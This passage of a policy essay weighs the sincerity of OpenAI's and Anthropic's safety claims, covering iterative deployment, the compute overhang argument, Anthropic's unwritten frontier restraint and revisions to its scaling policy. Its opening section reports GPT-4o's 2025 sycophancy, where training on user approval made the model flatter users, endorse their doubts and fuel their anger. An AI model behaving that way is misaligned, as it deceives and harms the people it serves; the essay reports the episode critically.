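A more detailed example comes from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several scoring signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the combination of this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

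OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, and the group seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched despite their concerns because the data were favourable. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

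Wider use of GPT-4o exposed sycophancy that OpenAI's tests had missed, as advocates of iterative deployment would predict. But OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time and had not included a test for it in its launch checks. Such a test might have found the fault without exposing the public to it, and OpenAI later said it would add one.

The A/B test is more awkward evidence, because it was itself a small release and it gave a misleading result. People often like being flattered, so a test that counts approval will tend to favour a flattering model, especially if the model's training has already rewarded approval. Developers can learn about a fault from use only if they measure something that the fault does not also improve.

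### How small the harms were, and how fast society adapted

Harm can be small because the system is weak or because few people use it. With GPT-3, OpenAI began with a private trial and opened access more widely once it was more confident that it could catch misuse. Control over access also helped with later models. OpenAI's 2024 account describes working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI could not have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies of the models.

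The GPT-4o update changed an existing model only modestly, but after the A/B test it reached everyone within two days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The quick withdrawal limited the damage, and nothing suggests a catastrophe, but some harms from flattery may take more than a few days to notice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy at OpenAI was prompted by Kashmir Hill's newspaper article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling." A developer watching for sudden trouble could easily miss a person who becomes a little more deluded each week. The prediction therefore holds best for harms that appear quickly and that the developer can reverse.

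The prediction about society is the hardest to check, because OpenAI has not said how much adaptation it expects or by when. Some adaptation occurred in 2019. The software company Hugging Face and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish a replication of GPT-2 in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and others. But the field did not agree on firm rules that year, and staged releases remained fragile. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and how the model leaked 12 days later.

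OpenAI estimated that detection software would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, a rare example of a numerical standard for adaptation. It released the full GPT-2 when its own tool was about 95% accurate. Waiting would probably have achieved little, since others had already built comparable models, but by that standard the release came before the adaptation.

The time available has also shrunk. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2, but made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Trager told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so slightly. In a 2026 plan, OpenAI proposed that the world should be able to slow frontier development when needed so that "societal resilience" can keep up. OpenAI thereby conceded that a series of releases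 may not, by itself, give society enough time.

### Models that the public has not used

The case for iterative deployment applies to released models, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 arose in internal testing. The public cannot adapt to a model it does not know exists, and limiting customers to weaker versions does not guarantee that the harm will stay small.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model exposed failures the company's tests had missed. OpenAI says it paused access, restored it with new safeguards, and came away with a stronger belief in the value of iterative deployment.

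That is fair in one sense, because real use again revealed what tests had missed. OpenAI's 2025 statement had also already mentioned limiting risky models to trusted users or controlled settings, so the company did not invent this wider meaning of deployment to suit the occasion. But the episode supports careful trials, which a developer can run without selling the model to anyone. If faults found in public and in private both count as successes for iterative deployment, neither kind can show that public release is safer than a longer private trial.

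### What the history suggests about sincerity

A company can be right that use reveals faults and still be looking for reasons to release. One way to check for that bias is to ask how the company's account of the past changed as caution became more expensive. In 2019 OpenAI had no product, so it lost no sales by delaying GPT-2. By 2025 it was competing to release models quickly, and Altman had said it would bring some releases forward because the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed its lead. It was then convenient for OpenAI to describe its caution in 2019 as part of an outdated theory.

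That counts somewhat against OpenAI, but costs and evidence had changed together. The company also had six more years of experience, which could justify a sincere change of view. The timing does not fit a purely commercial explanation very well, because ChatGPT was already a large business in March 2024, when OpenAI still described GPT-2's release with approval. OpenAI used the earlier account to show a government agency that it had long released models responsibly, and the later one to explain to the public why deployment helps safety. A company might emphasise different things for different readers without believing either account to be false, but here OpenAI gave different reasons for the same decision.

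The GPT-4o launch can also be read in several ways. Testers' hunches are often wrong, and a company that stopped whenever one of them felt uneasy might never release anything. Some of these testers worried about tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. A sincere company could have made the same choice. But seven weeks earlier Brundage had warned that OpenAI was setting the bar for acting on concerns too high, and here it gave favourable numbers more weight than a doubt that nobody could quantify. One launch cannot show whether this was a habit. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often testers' doubts had stopped a launch, and how often OpenAI had ignored doubts that turned out to be groundless.

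OpenAI's later explanation is modest evidence in its favour. The developer Willison (2025) had found the first notice "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one, in which OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts and called the launch a mistake. The public already knew about the flattery, so OpenAI had to say something, but it could have omitted the testers' doubts.

Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment can be excellent if developers use it partly to learn when to stop, so it is worth checking whether the lessons OpenAI draws from use ever make it more careful. Some have made it less careful. Eight days before the GPT-4o rollout, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, though this had been one of its main worries about GPT-2. Experience with GPT-3 gives the change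 some support, since other kinds of misuse had proved more varied than expected, but OpenAI holds most of the data that would show whether the worry had become unfounded.

Other lessons have made it stricter. After GPT-3, the company put more work into removing toxic text from training data. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even on testers' impressions alone and even when the A/B results looked good. Keeping that promise would be a sacrifice, because it means delaying updates that users seem to like. Outsiders would also find it hard to check, since they rarely hear about updates that a company decided not to launch.

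## The compute overhang argument and OpenAI's chip plans

Iterative deployment gives people time to adapt only if AI does not suddenly become much more capable between releases. In February 2023 Sam Altman argued that building AGI sooner would make such a jump less likely, because developers would have less spare computing power to use. Within a year he was trying to greatly expand the world's supply of AI chips, which by the same reasoning makes a jump more likely.

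The case suits the cost-change test because the compute overhang argument came to conflict with OpenAI's plans. In early 2023 the argument favoured building quickly, which suited the company. Once OpenAI wanted far more chips, sticking to the argument would have meant giving up some of them.

### Why building sooner might slow the takeoff

Forecasters use "timelines" for the time left until AGI arrives, and "takeoff" for the period in which AI becomes far more capable. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI measured takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, starts the clock earlier, when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and guesses that getting from there to AGI takes 10,000 times more effective compute. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.)

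Altman's post reported that "many of us" thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. One reason was that short timelines seemed to make coordination easier. Another was the overhang argument, which has four steps:

1. Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anyone is close to AGI.
2. The later the first AGI arrives, the more computing power its developer can buy or rent for it.
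3. The developer can use that power to train a larger system or to run many more copies, including copies that do AI research.
4. Stronger successors then follow quickly, and researchers have little time to test safety methods on the first AGI.

If AGI comes early, it may already need most of the available computing power, so its developer would have to wait for new chips to get more. Scott Alexander added in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that such growth is also conspicuous, since people would probably notice a billion-dollar chip order.

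For illustration, suppose the first AGI needs 100 units of computing power and its developer could obtain 1,000.

| When the first AGI appears | It needs | Its developer can obtain | Immediate expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Chip supply has doubled | 100 | 2,000 | 20 times |
| Supply has doubled and better methods have halved the system's needs | 50 | 2,000 | 40 times |

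Waiting could lead to the bottom row, because chips and methods both improve in the meantime. A chip-building programme leads to the middle row, as long as the extra chips don't make AGI arrive sooner.

New chip factories might bring AGI forward. Suppose developers never risk more than a tenth of the world's chips on a system before they know it works. AGI then arrives when world supply reaches 1,000, and developers can immediately expand tenfold, with or without the new factories. But the factories keep running afterwards. If they double the supply every year instead of every two years, it grows from 1,000 to 8,000 in three years instead of six, so the takeoff could still be faster.

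The argument also has a weakness unrelated to Altman's later plans. A reader of OpenAI's post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that developers in 2023 were nowhere near the limit of what they could spend on computing, so an AGI that arrived very soon would have had a large overhang to expand into. Alexander's rough estimates, published in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, support this. They put OpenAI's share of the world's computing capacity while training GPT-4 at about 1/2,000, and suggest that a model two generations later might need about a tenth. On those figures, an AGI the size of GPT-4 would have had far more room to grow than a later, larger one. The overhang argument is therefore stronger as a case against stopping research for ten years while chips improve than as a case for speeding up research already under way.

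### The $7 trillion plan

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Altman wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion to increase AI chip production. Under the plan, as summarised in Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024), OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build chip factories together. Fortune (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the value of all chips sold in 2023, and reported that Altman was already talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates.

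The Information reported the following week that Altman was not raising trillions of dollars. He had privately told people that $7 trillion was the total that all participants would need to invest over some years in chipmaking and in land and power for data centres. In March he denied ever saying that OpenAI was raising $7 trillion and called the story misinformation, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. In the same answer he said that the world should be "investing heavily to make a lot more compute".

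His explanation matters for judging how realistic the plan was, but it matters much less to the overhang argument. Extra chips enlarge an overhang no matter who pays for them, and Altman still wanted many more.

The day after the Journal's report, Lovely argued that the plan contradicted the 2023 post, because more chips would bring AGI sooner and speed up the takeoff, leaving less time for safety work before and after AGI. Lovely doubted the reported sums and predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but thought that any effort to expand the chip supply so much was hard to reconcile with the post. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be good to hear it from him.

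Alexander drew the same contrast on Astral Codex Ten and wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument were "feeling betrayed". He was less critical himself, writing that OpenAI seemed genuinely interested in safety, but only as far as safety was compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible.

The plan was also in some tension with a footnote in OpenAI's post, where Altman had described it as lucky that AGI seemed to require huge amounts of computing power, because the world would then know who was working on it. If chips become much more plentiful, more groups can get enough of them, and those groups become harder to track.

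### What OpenAI has built and said since

In September 2024 Altman gave another reason for increasing the supply of computing power. In an essay quoted by Fortune India, he wrote that without enough infrastructure AI would become "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. Cheap, abundant computing power might well prevent both outcomes. But someone worried about an overhang would also see a risk in that abundance, and would have to weigh it against the benefits.

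Fortune (2025) reported that by September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank were building an 800-acre data centre complex in Abilene, Texas, as the flagship of the Stargate project, and that OpenAI and Oracle were planning five more complexes. Altman said that all of this would still not meet the demand for ChatGPT alone. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* (2025) lists Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle among the partners in OpenAI's expansion. OpenAI also had its own chip team, which Altman said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* felt more like a research group than a chip company.

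The size of OpenAI's real commitments is uncertain. TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman's $1.4T spending "sell your shares" answer triggers widespread skepticism* (2025) noted that the companies had not published the terms of their deals, so outsiders could not tell how much of the $1.4 trillion OpenAI could cancel. The amount it has raised is easier to establish. In 2026 the interviewer in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* asked Altman about a $110 billion funding round from two weeks earlier. In August 2026 the newsletter The AI Corner put Stargate at $500 billion and reported that Altman wanted $5 trillion next.

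In February 2026, Altman said he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and found this stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. By his 2023 reasoning, a faster takeoff leaves less time to solve the safety problem, so an enormous expansion of computing power should look more worrying.

In a 2026 essay, OpenAI promises to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". That could be a valuable safeguard, but it could also create an overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a moratorium on large training runs leads directly to a larger overhang. If a company holds back training while its data centres keep growing, it will have more unused capacity when it starts again.

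### What could reconcile the plan with the argument

Chipmakers would have kept improving and selling chips whatever Altman did. In the same month as the Journal's report, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the world would need $1 trillion of new data centres within four to five years. If Altman was only proposing what others were about to build, his plan would have added little to the overhang. Orders and construction plans from before 2024 for a similar amount of capacity would support this defence. But Altman was calling for more investment, which suggests he expected that too little would be built without it. Alexander thought chip supply would grow anyway, but piecemeal and over decades, which he preferred because it left more time to prepare.

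A better defence starts from the difference between spending and hardware progress. Once somebody demonstrates AGI, investors will probably rush to buy computing power, which could increase the supply abruptly if they have spent little until then. After years of heavy spending, much of that increase will already have happened while AI was weaker. If developers also use every new chip as soon as they get it, no idle stock builds up, and they can learn from each increase in scale. Altman's remark about unmet demand for ChatGPT gives this some support.

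However, chip factories take years to build, so a shortage of them would help stop investors from expanding the chip supply overnight. A company can also move chips from serving customers to running a new system. Spending does not replace hardware progress either. Quartz reported that Huang told an audience computers would keep getting faster, so each dollar spent on them later buys more computing power. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* even lists a sudden increase in capital for computing as one possible cause of a jump in supply. Whether Altman's plan fits that description depends on how quickly the participants would have spent the money. This defence would be much more convincing if Altman had drawn the distinction before the plan became public, or had tied each expansion to what researchers had learned about safety from the last one.

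Another government might have built the factories anyway, creating the same overhang, in which case a developer that thought itself careful could reasonably want to control the chips. Evidence for this would be a specific foreign project of similar size and some reason to think that Altman's factories would replace it rather than add to it. His talks with the Emirati government make it harder to describe the plan as a way of keeping chips out of foreign control, although investing in the factories would not necessarily give the Emiratis control over them.

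Finally, Altman may have changed his mind. In 2025, OpenAI shifted to expecting continuous progress, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* also reports, and someone who expects steady progress has less reason to fear an overhang. OpenAI announced this a year after the chip plan, but the change may have begun earlier, since Altman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that progress felt "pretty continuous" to him.

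A public retraction, or a new reason given before the plan emerged, would be stronger evidence of an honest change of mind. In the March 2024 interview, Altman instead repeated that short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination, about five minutes after calling for much more computing power. He did not mention the overhang, one of the reasons he had originally given for that conclusion. In October 2025, OpenAI added a note to the 2023 post warning that the post's information about the company's structure was out of date. The note does not mention the overhang argument, though whoever wrote it may have been thinking only of the restructuring.

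### How much the case can show

If the overhang argument had persuaded OpenAI to build quickly, a plan that undermined the argument should have made the company reconsider its speed. It kept building quickly, so its main reasons were probably different. OpenAI's 2026 essay gives one that predates the overhang argument. From about 2017, the company sought much more computing power than it had originally planned because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. Another reason is the case for iterative deployment, which does not depend on an overhang.

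This doesn't prove that Altman disbelieved the argument when he made it. People often add a reason they sincerely believe to the one that motivates them, then fail to notice when it counts against their next decision. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict this, since the overhang would come to mind more readily when Altman was defending fast research than when he was planning chip factories. Someone using the argument strategically would do the same on purpose, so the case does little to distinguish motivated reasoning from deliberate strategy.

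Altman's silence counts somewhat against the view that he held the argument on its merits, because someone who had, and then changed his mind, would have had good reason to say so, especially after Lovely raised the question in public. But busy executives leave many criticisms unanswered. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of people who held such an argument on its merits would drop it without explanation, compared with 80% of those who made it for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and a reader who began at even odds would now put the chance that Altman held the argument on its merits at one in three.

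In 2023, one reader of OpenAI's post suspected that the argument rationalised what Altman wanted to do anyway. The chip plan fits that suspicion, which carries a little more weight than a theory critics invented afterwards because it came before the plan. But the overhang argument could still be right, whatever Altman's motives. If it is, people who found it convincing in 2023 have more reason to worry about OpenAI's data centres than people who never believed it.

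## Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Anthropic gave something up in 2022 when it had a working chatbot before ChatGPT existed and chose not to release it, whereas Altman gave up nothing by making the overhang argument. Several people, including an early investor, took this restraint as part of a lasting policy of not pushing the frontier. Anthropic now sells models that lead the field, and people still dispute whether it broke a promise or never made one.

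### Four kinds of costly signal

A signal can cost its sender something now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on what the sender does afterwards, which makes four combinations. Political scientists mostly worked with the two that James Fearon described in 1997, until Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added the others. The AI examples here come from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET paper by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner.

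| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

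One of Quek's everyday examples of a reducible cost is packing your bags before you threaten to move out. Packing takes effort, but the effort isn't wasted if you leave.

In 2017 Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one kind of cost and a level of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

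| Average rating | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at the low price. With the other three kinds, a cheap signal did no better than a free one, perhaps because paying little suggests that the sender would not pay more. Installment costs persuaded people least. Even at the high price, the rating rose only from 4.00 to 4.35, which could be due to chance. The rows are best read separately, because the ratings for free threats differed widely, which suggests that the wording alone affected people's answers.

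In the experiments, members of the public judged an imaginary threat of war, whereas a company's restraint is closer to a promise than a threat. The experiments also measured what persuades people, which may differ from what should persuade them.

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, as NDTV notes. Anthropic wrote that month in *Core views on AI safety* that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

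Amodei gave his reasons again on a podcast in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said the company had worried about starting an arms race that would push competitors to ship powerful models without adequate safeguards. He called the decision "very commercially expensive".

A company can fake a delay by claiming to have withheld a product that was not ready. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this "fakeability" among the factors that determine a signal's value. Anthropic described its decision publicly within months, so Amodei did not invent the story in 2026 to defend the company's record. But outsiders cannot tell how close Claude was to being finished in 2022.

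The loss may also look larger in hindsight. The loss that matters for judging sincerity is the one Anthropic expected in 2022, before anyone had seen how many people would use a chatbot. Still, it almost certainly expected some loss, since a product that interested nobody would not have started an arms race.

The delay also may not have worked. One critic suspected, with only about 30% confidence, that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and that this prompted much of the work on ChatGPT. If so, Anthropic made a sacrifice by waiting and got little of the benefit, which would count against the decision's effectiveness but not its motive.

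### Toner's reading of the delay, and Altman's response

*Decoding Intentions* presented the delay as a more successful signal than the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to provoke. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

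Quek divides installment costs into those a sender cannot escape and those it can stop incurring. Anthropic's were the second kind, because it could end its losses at any time by releasing a better model. Such a sender may also need to send a signal that ties its hands before observers can trust it to keep accepting the losses. A published promise to stay behind competitors would have been such a signal.

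Toner worked at CSET but also sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman took the paper as criticism of his company. He reprimanded her and sought her removal, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. Toner later said he had lied to other directors to get her off the board, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said the board was already seriously discussing firing him. It fired him in November 2023, but he returned within days and she resigned.

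The argument came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Toner and other former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility.

A chief executive can reasonably object when a director publishes praise for a rival. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer quoted by Willison (2023), suspected that the paper was only a pretext for expelling Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority to choose new directors. Either way, the quarrel is evidence about Altman's dealings with his board but reveals little about Anthropic. Toner's praise does carry some extra weight because she was on a competitor's board when she gave it.

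### What people say they were told

Anyone can compare a written commitment with what the company later does. A private assurance depends on the memory and honesty of the people in the conversation. An impression is weaker still, because a listener can form one from hints without anyone having promised anything.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, who talked with Amodei in late October 2022, remembered a more detailed policy, under which Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best models and wait for somebody else to move first. One critic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested in Anthropic, had formed the same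 belief as Moskovitz.

Moskovitz's version and Gwern's both concern what Anthropic would release, so neither would have stopped it from building the world's best model. Moskovitz's also allows small advances.

Several employees remember things differently. One researcher, who talked regularly with senior staff before joining, had heard of such a commitment only once, from an outsider repeating a rumour. The researcher had understood that the strategy was to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. Other employees said that holding back might have been a priority for a while but was never a policy. A critic replied that another member of staff had described belief in the commitment as widespread in 2022. The researcher knew of that remark and thought the critic had misdescribed it.

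Moskovitz and Gwern are unlikely to have both imagined the same assurance. But Gwern wrote his account after reading Moskovitz's, which may have shaped what he remembered, and both paraphrased Amodei instead of quoting him. Their accounts are evidence that Amodei gave some kind of private assurance, but they do not show how firm it was or whether he was describing a plan he felt free to change.

### What Anthropic published and what it told investors

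Anthropic's public statements suggested restraint without promising to stay behind the frontier. *Core views on AI safety* said that the company must make every effort to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also warned that too much caution could leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. On a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Amodei said that companies shouldn't be "racing ahead", and that safety work needed models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration, but had afterwards done a lot to "stay on the frontier".

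In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The RSP tied the pace of development to those safeguards rather than to what competitors had released. One employee thought this made the company's strategy clearer. A critic who then believed that Anthropic would stay at or behind the frontier had read the RSP and noticed nothing that contradicted this.

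But in a leaked 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic reportedly predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Some critics concluded that Amodei must have misled either the investors or the people who thought he was holding back.

Gwern saw no direct contradiction between the pitch and his account of the policy, because a company can be far ahead in its laboratory without selling its best model. It could hold back improvements and release them only if a newcomer became a threat, which would discourage newcomers from trying. But it is harder to believe that investors would put in billions of dollars on the understanding that Anthropic would never sell a better product than its main competitor.

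### From Claude 3 to Claude Fable 5.2

The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and described its largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Willison wrote in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4's benchmark scores in the year since its release.

Opus's lead was narrow. It scored 86.8% on a broad test of knowledge, against 86.4% for its nearest rival, according to Understanding AI's *Claude 3*. Anthropic noted in its announcement that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4 than the GPT-4 scores in its comparison. When one user tried 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3.

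Whether the launch broke the commitment that Moskovitz described depends on the word "meaningfully", which nobody had defined. Anthropic could say it had barely moved the frontier, but that would be hard to reconcile with its advertising. One defender suggested treating the marketing as separate from the company's real views. A critic answered that if outsiders cannot use a company's public statements as evidence, they cannot hold it to any commitment.

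Later releases showed that Anthropic would sell a leading model. In November 2026 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in its index. Anthropic had held back Mythos that spring, limiting it to roughly 50 vetted cybersecurity partners, as The Next Web reports, but it was concerned about cyberattacks, not about overtaking its rivals.

### A broken promise or an outdated plan

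Anthropic's best defence is that the reason for holding back had disappeared. In 2022 it could hope to prevent a race by keeping Claude private. By 2024 OpenAI and Google were already competing, so withholding Claude 3 would have had large drawbacks and done much less to prevent a race. Someone who sincerely believed the original argument would have reconsidered the policy at that point.

In its Claude 3 announcement, Anthropic also hypothesized that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Amodei makes a similar point in his case for a race to the top. One outside defender added that a close rival would reduce the profits investors could expect from OpenAI, so they would invest less in it.

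Another commenter found it implausible that a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment would keep a promise never to advance the field. Listeners therefore had good reason to be sceptical, but that does little to excuse anyone who encouraged them to believe the promise.

The critics' best point is that Anthropic could have explained the change in a paragraph. It could have said in the RSP that it no longer planned to stay behind competitors, or answered the people who asked after the Claude 3 launch whether it now intended to push the frontier. Weeks later, even a commenter who thought there had been an honest miscommunication was disappointed that Anthropic had not clarified its commitments. In the meantime, the older belief helped Anthropic, because some people supported the company or considered working there on the understanding that it wasn't racing. If its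 leaders knew this and said nothing, they benefited from a misunderstanding without having to lie. They may instead have heard the rumour once or twice and thought little of it, which would have been careless, since the issue mattered to their supporters.

The cost-change test gives a mixed result. Anthropic held back while it had no leading product to sell and stopped once it had one, which fits a commercial explanation. But the race had also begun by then, as the innocent explanation requires. A 2022 document saying that the policy would lapse once a competitor started the race would strongly favour the innocent explanation, while a message from the same period calling the policy useful for reassuring donors would favour strategic justification.

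The public record gives good reason to think that Anthropic let influential people believe it had made a firmer commitment than it was prepared to publish. The record does not show that the company broke a written promise.

### What the delay can prove

When a company accepts a loss to avoid a race, it shows that avoiding the race was worth at least that much to it at the time, but not how much more, if any, it would have been willing to lose.

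Suppose an observer thinks three kinds of company are equally likely. To avoid a race, the first would give up nothing, the second up to $500 million in any one decision, and the third up to $50 billion. If the company then forgoes $100 million, it can't be the first kind, so the chance that it would accept a loss of $10 billion rises from one in three to one in two. Ten more decisions that each cost $100 million would leave the chance at one in two, because both remaining kinds would make all of them. Only a decision that would cost more than $500 million could distinguish the two.

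In 2022 Anthropic was a young company giving up an early position in a market that barely existed. Two years later, holding Claude 3 at the level of its rivals would have meant giving up sales of a finished product in a market everybody could see, with investors waiting for a return. Someone who sincerely made the first sacrifice might refuse to make the second. The company's leaders, staff and investors could also come to value restraint less over time, so an old sacrifice is weaker evidence of what they would do today.

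The delay is therefore evidence in Anthropic's favour about its motives in 2022, but it could not guarantee what the company would do once holding back meant giving up more. A supporter who needed that guarantee should have asked for the policy in writing, including when Anthropic would abandon it.

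## Anthropic's commitment to pause, and its removal in 2026

Anthropic published a promise to pause, though never one to stay behind its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 committed the company to stop training and releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. It publishes and dates each version of the policy, so outsiders can check later accounts of the promise against the text.

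### The original commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards against misuse and theft of the model, or wait until they were ready.

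Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In its post about the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It had expected some of the later safeguards to be beyond the ability of any single company, and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them.

The commitment also had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, explain that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's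 thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the commitment, widens the exception, makes the testing rules more flexible |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI that does AI research into a lower and a higher one |
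| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removes the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives a trust that oversees the company more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
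| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold |

Version 2.2 narrowed the security requirement in the same month that Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards. The company said the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get around the safeguards than to have an employee steal the model. That is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier.

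### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's commitment to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. It also stopped specifying safeguards for more than one level ahead. Protection against theft by state-backed attackers became a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did.

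Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also changed its starting point. The old policy started from strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors lacked similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which the company strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

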